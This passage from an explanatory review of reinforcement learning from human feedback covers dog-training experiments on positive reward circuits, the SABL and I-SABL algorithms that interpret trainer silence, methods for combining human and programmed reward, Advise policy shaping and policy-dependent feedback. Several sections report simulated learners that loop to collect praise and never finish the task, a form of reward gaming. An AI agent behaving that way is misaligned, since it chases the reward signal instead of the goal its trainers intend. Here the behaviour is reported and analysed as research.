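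A trainer who marks every move as right (+1) or wrong (−1) would praise all four steps. But suppose the dog goes up, up and right, then down twice through the garden and left to where it started. The trainer praises the first three moves, punishes the two in the garden and praises the last one for leaving the garden. The loop earns 4 − 2 = +2, so a dog that maximises its total reward earns more by walking the loop before going home. A dog that treats each number as a judgment of one move learns the route from the same feedback.

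A trainer who wanted to set incentives could remove the loop by praising the dog only at the house or by punishing wrong moves more heavily. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that people who create positive circuits and leave them in place when a learner exploits them are not treating rewards as incentives.

### Rating single moves

In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible move on the grid. They responded to each move with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Afterwards they said whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to nothing. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing.

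These answers let the researchers look for positive circuits without assuming that a treat exactly cancels a shock. They counted a loop through the garden as positive only if the person's own answers implied that a dog would want the feedback it received along the way. A walk back and forth between two path tiles counted if the person had rewarded both moves. By this test, 36 of the 39 people had "knowingly" produced at least one positive circuit.

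"Knowingly" is a strong word here, because the result shows that people's feedback contains circuits but not that people had noticed them. Each dog moved once and disappeared, so nobody saw a dog complete a circuit, and a person can believe that dogs like praise without adding up the rewards a circuit would give.

A general bias towards praise does not explain the circuits either. The average response was almost neutral, at −0.03, though this partly reflects how many of the 24 moves were wrong.

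The slider mixed physical treatment with words, and people might have meant a shock as an incentive but a scolding as a message. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half used a physical scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and half used a verbal scale that ran from harsh scolding to strong praise. A positive circuit was produced by 36 of the 40 people using the physical scale and 35 of the 40 using the verbal one. People apparently use physical and verbal feedback in much the same way, at least with virtual dogs.

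### Trainers who rewarded permitted places

Ho and colleagues grouped the original 39 people by their patterns of feedback. Fifteen did what the communication hypothesis predicts, rewarding correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog whenever it stepped onto the path, even if it was walking away from the house, and punished it whenever it stepped into the garden. The other eight fell into several small groups.

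Neither hypothesis had predicted the group that rewarded places. Its feedback works badly as an incentive, because a dog can collect praise forever by walking up and down the path. It also works badly as the kind of communication the researchers had modelled, because a dog next to the house that gets equal praise for going in and for turning back cannot tell which move is correct.

Most of these people had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when describing it beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that the trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or assuming that the dog could tell path from garden. The instructions may also have encouraged them, because they included two rules about places as well as a destination. The dogs were supposed to go into the house "by staying along the path and staying out of the ...".

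So nearly everyone produced circuits, but the more specific claim that people label actions as correct or incorrect fits fewer than half of them well. The group sizes also depend on the method. In their first report of this experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues measured the similarity between people differently and got groups of 17, 17 and 5. Only one person in that analysis gave feedback that looked like a set of incentives.

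### Praise for a dog that already knows the way

Trainers might begin with generous praise and withdraw it as the learner improves, which would eventually remove the circuits. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people each train a single dog over eight "game days". The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of what the trainer did, but the trainers believed it was responding to them. It performed perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the six-step loop through the garden on day eight.

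On that last day, the loop still earned an average of +0.67, compared with +1.20 for the same moves in the first experiment. Praise for correct steps along the way had fallen only to about 0.65, out of a maximum of 1.

Trainers may need more than two perfect days to stop praising, so the researchers ran a longer version with 41 other people, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. Praise for the correct steps fell further, to about 0.43. Trainers now gave the loop an average of +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55).

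This weakens the main claim. After a week of good behaviour, the circuit the researchers had chosen to test for had mostly disappeared, as the incentive hypothesis would predict for a trainer who gradually corrects the incentives. Ho and colleagues reply that other circuits may have remained, and that a trainer who wanted to remove this one could have done so much sooner with slightly more punishment. Trainers also had no reason to correct anything, because the dog had not been exploiting the circuit.

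The simplest version of the communication hypothesis doesn't predict the decline either. If +1 means "correct", a correct step should earn the same +1 on day 12 as on day 2. People seem to have taken the dog's progress into account, perhaps because a dog learns less from praise once it knows the way.

### Six learners that responded to feedback

The third experiment used learners that actually learned from their trainers. In each of three studies, 180 people trained one of six learners for ten game days. A day ended when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps. Four learners maximised reward. Two of them used a form of Q-learning and two planned ahead with a map of the grid, and one of each pair started out expecting high rewards everywhere. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which actions the trainer considered correct.

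In the first study, the learner was a dog that took a random action 20% of the time. In the second, the dog never acted at random, so trainers could see more clearly what it had learned. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy with muddy feet who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and trainers could only praise or scold him.

People taught all six learners to keep mostly to the path. They could also teach the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as signals, but the reward-maximising learners often stayed on the path collecting praise and never completed the task. This difference in success appeared in all three studies.

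Among the reward-maximisers, those that planned with a map generally did worse than those that used Q-learning, although planning is the more powerful method. The planners were better at finding reward, so they were also better at finding the circuits. Knox and Stone suspected something similar of VI-TAMER in the episodic task with a pit.

Trainers did not reduce the rewards that learners were exploiting. They gave reward-maximising learners no less praise than the others for the three correct steps before the goal. In the first study, they gave slightly more of this praise to the planners, which were the best at exploiting it.

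Ho and colleagues used simulated teachers that followed fixed rules to test whether the reward-maximisers could be taught in ten short days. Some teachers gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path, punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards, and gave nothing for the correct steps in between. These teachers trained all six learners. Teachers that praised every correct step succeeded mainly with the learners that treated feedback as signals. The reward-maximisers could therefore be taught, but not with the kind of feedback that people gave.

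The simulations also show that the learners that read rewards as signals were the less demanding sort, since they could learn from incentives too. People's success in training them is therefore weak evidence that people were signalling. The praise for intermediate steps is better evidence, because a trainer setting incentives had good reason to withdraw it.

People who reward places give equal praise for walking either way along the path, which should have confused these learners. Most of them still learned the whole route, so rewarding places may be less common, or may not last as long, when people train one learner and watch it go the wrong way.

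### Why a learner should treat rewards as messages

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argued in *Social is special* that learners ought to treat a teacher's rewards differently from other rewards. A person who finds honey has to work out for herself which actions lead to more of it, but a teacher may already know which actions lead to reward and can pass that knowledge on. The learner therefore does best to treat the teacher's praise as information about an action's value, meaning all the reward it can be expected to lead to, rather than as one more reward to collect.

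One of several reasons given for treating rewards as messages about the right action is that lessons last after the teacher leaves. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she has no reason to continue when he leaves the room. If she takes his praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, she can continue, because the absence of praise doesn't change that belief.

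A learner can also draw conclusions about actions that nobody has judged. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair next to the kitchen counter, which has a shiny knife on it. He can work out that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are bad too, because climbing onto the chair is bad as a step toward them. Similarly, if a teacher praises only the best action available, praise for one action implies that the others are no better. Ordinary rewards don't support such inferences, since someone who finds honey in one tree learns nothing about the tree next to it.

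Finally, the teacher has less work to do. If a pigeon takes a reward for stepping towards a button as information about the button, the teacher does not need to watch for retreats and punish them.

This argument is about how learners should behave when their teacher is knowledgeable and well-meaning, and it doesn't establish how people teach. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had rarely tested the necessary abilities in people learning from praise and punishment, so most of their evidence comes from studies of imitation. Some more direct evidence comes from children who received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered it. But the rewarded children may also have eaten enough of it to get used to the taste.

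The 2017 argument also differs from the 2019 model in what a reward means. In the model, a reward means that the action was correct, so every correct step should earn about the same. If rewards convey value, and later rewards count for less, steps closer to the goal should earn more. In most of the 2019 experiments with a single learner, people gave larger rewards for steps closer to the house. This pattern fits the value interpretation slightly better, although people may simply get more excited as the dog approaches the door.

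### Punishment between people

In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to punishment in four experiments. People expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred the harmless one. They readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected learning to depend on how easily the person punished could work it out.

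A harmless punishment gives people no incentive to change their behaviour, so the first of these results is hard to explain if people think of punishment purely as an incentive. But the experiments mostly test what people expect punishment to do, so they don't show that harmless punishments work. People may also expect different things from a program on a screen than from another person.

Later work has applied this idea more to relations between people than to training dogs. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* models punishers as also considering what onlookers will conclude about their values and motives. In research described in MIT's *Learning from punishment*, people read about punishments in imaginary societies. How much a punishment changed their opinions depended on their existing beliefs about the authority and about how wrong the act was.

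Both findings make it harder to treat a reward as a simple message about the right action. If they carry over to training agents, a trainer who knows that a researcher is watching may be reluctant to press the shock button whatever the dog has done, and the algorithm would record this reluctance as a judgement of the dog's action. Neither source tests this, so it is a guess.

### Whether trainers adapt

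Ho and colleagues found no sign that trainers changed their rewards to suit a reward-maximising learner. Knox and Stone, by contrast, found that trainers shifted to mostly negative feedback when γ was 0.99 or 1, and concluded that people appear to adapt to the algorithm they are training.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Knox and Stone compared the totals of positive and negative reward, which also depend on how badly the robot behaved. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the feedback on the same three correct steps for each learner. But their comparison would miss a trainer who kept praising the correct steps and punished retreats more heavily. If trainers did this, it usually didn't stop the learners from exploiting the circuits.

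The conditions also differed. Knox and Stone's trainers pressed a key to give negative feedback, while those in the third experiment chose between scolding a dog and giving it a shock. Knox and Stone's trainers worked on a grid of 30 cells for up to 300 moves, compared with nine tiles and at most 100 moves in the third experiment. A hundred moves leaves little time to notice that a dog is looping for praise, guess why and try something else. The experiments therefore show how people teach at first, but not what they would do after hours of practice with a learner that kept exploiting them.

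All three experiments used the same map. Praising every correct move takes little effort on a four-step route, but few people would do it for 400 steps. On a longer task, trainers might save their rewards for important moments, which would make their feedback more like the incentives that worked for the simulated teachers.

The result also depends on the day ending at the house. In a continuing version of the task, marking every move as right or wrong would create good incentives, because the correct route would earn an average of 1 point per step and the loop only a third of a point. Rewarding places would still fail, because walking up and down the path would also earn 1 point per step.

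### Communication or short-sighted incentives

Another objection is that the two hypotheses make the same predictions if the learner heavily discounts future rewards, as Ho, Littman and colleagues pointed out in 2015. A trainer who thinks a dog cares only about getting a biscuit now would reward each correct step as an incentive, and so produce the same circuits that the researchers took as evidence of communication.

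People's answers about dogs' preferences only partly rule this out. Most thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, so they believed that dogs weigh up a series of events. But they may not have believed that a dog would plan a trip through the garden to earn the praise.

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that a simple learner that reads feedback as signals about the right action amounts to one that keeps a running total of the rewards for each action in each state. If it keeps the average instead, it is a Q-learner with γ = 0, like TAMER. People's success with learners that read feedback as signals may therefore show only that people teach best when the learner ignores future rewards.

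Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people to train Q-learners with different settings. The learner was a dog that stood on the last of four tiles in a row, next to its front door, and had to learn to walk towards the door from every tile. They proved that a perfect teacher who knows how the learner works needs the same number of steps on average, 11 in this task, whatever the learner's discount factor γ and learning rate. Any difference in how hard people find these learners to teach must therefore come from the people. Participants taught fairly efficiently when γ was small and the learning rate was large, though still less well than the perfect teacher. Showing them how each possible reward would change the dog's estimates helped only a little.

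The task also tests the communication hypothesis in a way the garden does not. Moving towards the door is always correct, so a trainer who only marked moves as right or wrong would praise the dog for going home. The dog would keep going home and reach the far tiles only by luck. To teach the whole row, the trainer first has to punish a correct move or reward a wrong one, then reverse the lesson once the dog has reached the far end. Many people managed this, which suggests that they can use rewards to steer a learner when marking its moves would not be enough.

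## Inferring the intended behaviour from praise, punishment and silence

If rewards are comments on actions, a program can work backwards from them to the target policy, the behaviour that the trainer wants. Ho and colleagues used Bayes' rule for their learners that read feedback as signals:

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here π* is one possible target policy, and P(π*) is its probability before any feedback. Each later factor is the probability that a trainer who wanted π* would give response f to action a in state s. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the product for every possible policy, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

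The later factors make up the feedback likelihood. To specify it, the designer has to state how probable each possible trainer response is after a right action and after a wrong one. Praise is more likely after a right action and punishment after a wrong one, but silence could indicate either. Silence is also very common; Cobot's users, for example, responded to only about one in twenty of its unprompted actions.

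### A model of when trainers stay silent

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), an algorithm whose feedback likelihood includes silence. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes SABL at greater length and adds experiments.

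In SABL's model, the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and misjudges it with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. This gives the following probabilities:

| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
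| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Praise is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, regardless of how often the trainer stays silent. When ε = 0.1, it is nine times as likely. The meaning of silence depends on the trainer.

Suppose a trainer makes no errors and stays silent after 90% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones. Silence is then 4.5 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. The agent has four actions, only one of which is right, and at first each is equally likely to be the right one. If the agent tries one and the trainer says nothing, the probability that this action is right rises from 25% to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.2) = 60%. A second silence after the same action raises it to 87%.

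A learner that treats silence as a reward of zero discards this evidence. It can even lower its estimate for an action the trainer silently approves of, as in the earlier Q-learning example.

SABL updates its probabilities separately for each situation, so with 12 situations and four actions it needs to store only 48 probabilities, even though there are almost 17 million possible policies. In each situation, it takes the most probable action. It ignores the strength of feedback, and if a trainer responds several times to one action, it uses only the last response, which lets her correct a mistake.

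### Four feedback strategies

Loftin and colleagues divided trainers' strategies into four types, based on whether the trainer stayed silent more or less than half the time after right actions, and whether they did so after wrong ones. The table shows how many training sessions by volunteers and by paid Mechanical Turk workers fell into each type.

| Strategy | Mostly silent after | What silence suggests | Volunteers | Paid workers |
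|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Neither | Usually little | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Wrong actions | The action was wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Right actions | The action was right | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Both | Usually little | 3 | 10 |

The trainer in the example above is punishment-focused, a strategy that was rare in both groups. Volunteers were reward-focused in 55% of their sessions, but paid workers in only 11%. Recruitment probably explains much of this difference. Some volunteers came from online dog-training communities, and dog trainers often give treats for good behaviour and ignore the rest. In the first of two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers also earned a bonus if the agent learned well, and the researchers counted only sessions in which it learned at least half the task.

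Trainers who did respond made few mistakes. Loftin and colleagues used the responses to right and wrong actions to estimate an average error rate of 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the paid studies. One volunteer reported "hitting the wrong buttons".

### Estimating the strategy during training

A new trainer's silence rates are unknown at first, but an algorithm can infer her strategy from her silences in situations where explicit feedback has already established the correct action. If she has repeatedly praised the agent for going left in one place and says nothing when it goes right there, she is probably reward-focused. The algorithm can then treat her silence in other places as disapproval.

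Inferring SABL (I-SABL) does this with expectation maximisation, a standard method for estimating one unknown when it depends on another. After each action and the trainer's response, or lack of one, I-SABL goes through these steps:

1. It starts from a random guess at the target policy.
2. It considers every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ from 0 to 1, and weights each by how well it would explain the feedback so far if the guess were correct.
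3. It uses those weights to calculate how much a silence should count, and in which direction.
4. In each situation it picks the action with the highest score, which gives a new guess, and it repeats steps 2 to 4 until the guess stops changing.

An action's score is:

α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

How much a silence counts compared with praise depends on the error rate and the silence rates. If the program were certain of the strategy, α would be the natural logarithm of (1 − ε)/ε, and β the logarithm of the equivalent ratio for silence. With ε = 0.1 and the silence rates of 90% and 20%, α is 2.2 and β is 1.1, so two silences count for about as much as one piece of praise. If the silence rates were swapped, β would be −1.1 and each silence would count against the action.

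### Tests with volunteers

The volunteers trained an animated dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog had to run towards the correct side. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so positive circuits could not arise. The studies therefore compare ways of interpreting feedback on single actions.

In the first study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two algorithms that average rewards of +1 and −1. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0, as Cobot did. Of 126 people, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dogs learned the right response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

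Silence cannot explain this gain over the TAMER-like algorithm, because the researchers set SABL's two silence rates equal, which makes it ignore silence too. The gain may come partly from how the algorithms recover from trainers' mistakes. The averaging algorithms added up the responses each time the dog took an action, then averaged the totals, so a trainer who accidentally punished a right action twice in a row would give it an average of −2. A wrong action that she punished once each time would stay at −1 however often the dog repeated it, and the dog would never return to the right one. In SABL, each new punishment makes the wrong action less probable. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

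The second study does show that interpreting silence helps, because it compared I-SABL with the version of SABL that ignored silence. I-SABL dogs learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, and SABL dogs in 23%. The two were about equally quick to learn half or three-quarters of the task, perhaps because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can estimate the trainer's strategy. Only 26 of 43 people finished training a dog. Most sessions were reward-focused, so silence carried a lot of information. The gain would probably be smaller with trainers like the paid workers, who usually responded to everything.

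### When the assumed strategy is wrong

Loftin and colleagues also used simulated trainers to teach an agent routes across a grid of 225 cells. The agent had to work out which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted. The table gives the average number of steps it needed.

| Trainer's strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
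|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Assuming a balanced strategy only slows learning, because the program ignores silence, whereas assuming the opposite of the trainer's strategy misleads the agent. In this experiment, a reward-focused trainer stayed silent after about 86% of wrong actions. A program that took her to be punishment-focused would infer from each of those silences that the action was about six times as likely to be right as wrong. The agent would grow more confident in its mistakes, and the trainer would seldom punish them.

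I-SABL avoided this, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated trainers followed SABL's model exactly and never changed strategy, and I-SABL had to choose between only three strategies. Real trainers sometimes change strategy. In the first volunteer study, people kept to one type of strategy in 85% of sessions, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. One volunteer ignored early mistakes because the dog was new to the task, then punished them once it had learned. I-SABL estimates one pair of silence rates for the whole session, so it would misinterpret some of that volunteer's silences.

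SABL also treats every response as feedback on the action just performed, so it would count a reward sent in advance, like those in Sophie's Kitchen, as evidence for the wrong action.

### Combining a trainer's reward with a programmed one

SABL learns only from the trainer, but many tasks also have a programmed reward, called environmental reward. In these tasks, a trainer's feedback can speed up learning without defining the whole task. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways to combine a finished TAMER reward model with the algorithm Sarsa(λ) on the mountain car task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested the four most successful and added a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright.

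In the table, Ĥ is the predicted human reward, Q is the value the agent has learned from environmental reward, and β sets the strength of the trainer's influence.

| Method | How the program uses Ĥ |
|---|---|
| Action biasing | Adds β × Ĥ to Q only when choosing an action |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, and otherwise chooses as usual |
| Q augmentation | Adds β × Ĥ to Q both when choosing and when updating |
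| Reward shaping | Adds β × Ĥ to the environmental reward |

Action biasing did best in 2010, followed by control sharing. In 2012 these two were clearly the most effective. On both tasks they beat Sarsa(λ) alone and the reward model alone, in total reward and in final performance. Q augmentation came next. Reward shaping helped on mountain car but made no significant difference on the pole task, even at the best value of β that Knox and Stone tried.

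Influencing the choice of action can be safer than reward shaping because it doesn't change what the agent learns from environmental reward. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and the reward model predicts 1.5 for each move in a loop. With β = 1, reward shaping gives each of those moves a total reward of 0.5, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal. With action biasing, the agent may enter the loop at first, but it keeps learning that each move gives −1, so the value of looping can fall until another action scores higher despite the predicted praise.

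In these experiments, β also shrank over time for every method except Q augmentation. Once β is small, an agent that used action biasing has accurate values to act on, while one that used reward shaping may have to unlearn inflated values.

Potential-based shaping would avoid the loop. One of the eight methods in the 2010 experiment used it, with the trainer's highest predicted reward in each state as that state's potential. This method had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that human reward mostly shows which action is better in a given state and gives little information about which states are better.

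Sarsa(λ) alone learned best when its value estimates started too high, because the agent then tries everything. When it was combined with a reward model, low starting estimates worked better. If the estimates start too high, the actions the trainer favours lose value first simply because the agent tries them first, and the others begin to look better.

These experiments all used a reward model from a trainer who had already finished. In 2012 Knox and Stone also let a trainer give feedback while the agent was learning from environmental reward. Their program increased β in the parts of the task that had recently received training, and reduced it gradually when training stopped. Action biasing and control sharing both did better than Sarsa(λ) alone, but each condition had only three runs and the trainer was one of the researchers, so the results suggest that the methods can help but are weak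 evidence of how much.

### Policy shaping

Action biasing still needs someone to decide how many points of environmental reward a trainer's approval is worth. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, avoided this by turning feedback into probabilities. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each response as a label saying that the action was right or wrong. It assumes that a label is correct with probability C, which they call the trainer's consistency. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that an action is right is:

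C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. With C = 0.5, it is 0.5 for any Δ, because the labels are no better than coin tosses.

That formula treats each action independently. If only one action in a state can be right, evidence for one is evidence against the rest, so Advise gives each action a weight proportional to (C/(1 − C))^Δ. With two actions, the labelled action's probability of being right is still 0.94. With four actions, three of them unlabelled, it is 16/(16 + 3), or 0.84.

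Advise then multiplies these probabilities by those the agent has learned from environmental reward. Suppose a frog at a roadside can hop or wait, and environmental reward so far gives waiting a probability of 0.7. The trainer's labels give hopping a probability of 0.94. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for hopping and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for waiting, so after scaling the frog hops with a probability of 0.87. If further experience raised the probability of waiting to 0.99, the same labels would make the frog hop with a probability of only 0.14. The balance between the two sources depends on how much evidence each provides, and no one has to set a β.

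A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, objected that counting labels amounts to converting them into values. The objection is partly fair, since Δ is a running total. But Advise never adds Δ to the agent's reward, so an agent cannot gain extra reward by repeating a loop of actions to increase Δ.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the trainer. When the program labelled every action correctly, Advise beat action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in both games. When the program labelled every action but was right only 55% of the time, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as an agent without a trainer, while the other three methods did worse, control sharing much worse. At the same accuracy in Frogger, only control sharing did clearly worse than an agent without a trainer, and the other three methods,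 including Advise, made little difference. Action biasing beat Advise in Pac-Man when the trainer labelled half the actions with 80% accuracy.

These tests favoured Advise, because the researchers gave it the true value of C. They had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. When they set Advise's C to 0.55 and the true value was 0.8, most of the benefit disappeared. Setting it to 1 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

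### Human teachers and the meaning of their silence

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested Advise, which ignores silence, with 26 people and then tried giving silence a meaning. They watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The game paused after each move, which removed most of the difficulty of timing the feedback. An agent then played 1,000 games using their labels, with C set to 0.7.

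Agents averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on the other with people's labels, 444 and 372 with labels from a program based on a winning strategy, and 426 and 354 with no labels. The researchers had expected the program's labels to work better than people's. But the program used only one strategy and marked good moves as bad when they belonged to another, whereas people accepted several.

People stayed silent about 30% of the time. When the researchers counted each silence as a "right" label, the agents learned faster than when they counted it as "wrong". This held even for labels from people they had told to stay silent when Pac-Man was not doing very well.

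The quality of the moves in the videos could explain the result even if people do not mean silence as approval. The researchers had played the games themselves, and their moves were much better than random ones. Labelling every move "right", without asking anyone, also worked better than labelling every move "wrong". Cederborg and colleagues accept that the quality of the moves accounts for part of the result. Among Loftin's volunteers, silence more often followed a wrong action, so no single reading of silence is safe for all trainers and tasks.

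Instructions did not solve the problem either. People who were told that Pac-Man would take silence as approval gave less useful labels, and average scores fell to 447 and 371. Telling people that silence would count as criticism made little difference.

Some systems try to get feedback from the brain activity of trainers who press nothing. Poole and Lee review work on error-related potentials, electrical signals that appear in the brain within about half a second of seeing a mistake. People produce these signals automatically, so a silent trainer may still be sending feedback. But the program has to separate them from other brain activity, so a reading that shows no error may be wrong.

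### Several trainers of unknown reliability

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended Advise to several trainers and removed the need to know C in advance. Their program alternates between estimating which actions are right and estimating how often each trainer agrees with those estimates.

Labels from reliable trainers then carry more weight. A "right" label multiplies the odds in favour of an action by 9 if the trainer has C = 0.9, but by only 1.5 if C = 0.6. If a trainer is usually wrong, with C = 0.2, the same label divides the odds by 4, so even someone who deliberately misleads the agent can provide useful information once the program has estimated that their C is low.

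After each episode, the program also picks the actions whose correctness is most uncertain, given the labels so far and the agent's own experience, and requests labels only for those. This should make silence easier to interpret, because a missing label usually means that the program did not request one. However, trainers comment only after the episode, so they cannot correct the agent while it acts.

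Erskine and colleagues tested the method on three simple games and on controlling blood sugar in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Asking about uncertain actions sped up learning in most of the tasks, and the method beat the alternatives at controlling blood sugar. But all the feedback came from a program, so it is still unclear how well the method can estimate the reliability of people whose errors are not random. Two trainers who share a misconception would agree, and the method could then rate them as reliable even though both are wrong.

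Other work from 2025 also chooses its questions or pools answers from a crowd, but it learns from comparisons. Erskine and colleagues describe DUO, which selects informative and varied pairs of behaviours for people to compare, and a method by Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern that combines comparisons from many people. Such systems typically assume that there is no environmental reward and focus on learning an accurate reward model.

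## Feedback that depends on how well the learner is doing

TAMER, SABL and Advise all assume that a trainer's opinion of an action does not depend on how the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and found that it fails. People tended to praise a mediocre move from a learner that had been doing badly, and to punish the same move from one that had already been doing that well or better. Feedback on an action is called policy-dependent when it varies with the learner's current behaviour in this way.

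### The same step from three dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The map was a grid two cells high and five wide, according to *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), a thesis by one of the team. The dog started in the second cell of the bottom row and had to reach the right-hand end of that row as fast as possible while avoiding the two green cells in between.

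Participants heard that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. A good dog went around them along the top row, which took five moves. An alright dog also went around them, but it first stepped left, away from the goal, so it took seven moves.

Each person watched three walks and responded to every move with a slider from −50 to 50, marked with shocks, scolding, praise and treats. In the first two walks, the dog behaved as its label suggested. In the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared people's responses to the first move of that third walk, the step to the left.

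| First two walks | Condition | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improving | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Degrading | −10.8 | −18 |

The feedback people gave the improving dog differed significantly from the feedback they gave each of the other two dogs (p < 0.01), and those two did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but trainers would also give less feedback if they were tired. Tiredness doesn't explain why people punished one dog and praised another for the same step.

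MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part, and the result concerns one move on one map. The labels themselves may have influenced the feedback, since someone told that a dog is bad may expect little of it before seeing it move. Under either explanation, the trainer's number depends on something besides the state and the action.

### Why a reward model cannot represent such feedback

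A TAMER reward model makes one prediction for each state and action. In this experiment the state was the starting cell and the action was a step to the left, yet the typical response was 24 for one dog and about −24 for another. A model trained equally on both would predict roughly 0, which matches neither response. More data or a larger network would not help, because the model's input does not include how the learner had been behaving. Giving recent feedback more weight would help only once the trainer had sent enough new numbers to outweigh the old ones.

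*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of methods that adapt rewards and other guidance during training, makes the same distinction. It treats policy-dependent feedback as mathematically different from an ordinary reward function and closer to an advantage. It therefore puts Deep TAMER among the methods that replace the reward, and MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm among those that guide the policy without changing the reward. In its comparison, no method driven by live human interaction adds the trainer's numbers to a programmed reward. The review covers only a selection of methods, so others may do this, but there is a good reason to avoid it. If the feedback changes whenever the learner improves, the combined reward that the agent is trying to maximise changes too.

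### Measuring an action against the current policy

The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), changes with the policy in the way the experiment suggests. Suppose an agent makes one decision. The good action is worth 1, the bad one is worth 0, and the agent picks the good one with probability p. The value of the state is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the good action's advantage is 1 − p and the bad action's is −p.

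| p | Feedback for the good action | Feedback for the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

A trainer who followed this table would praise an inexperienced agent warmly for a correct action and barely punish its mistakes. Once the agent was usually right, she would praise a correct action only slightly and punish a mistake severely. Her feedback for the correct action is always 1 higher than for the wrong one, so her preference between them stays the same while the standard she judges them by changes.

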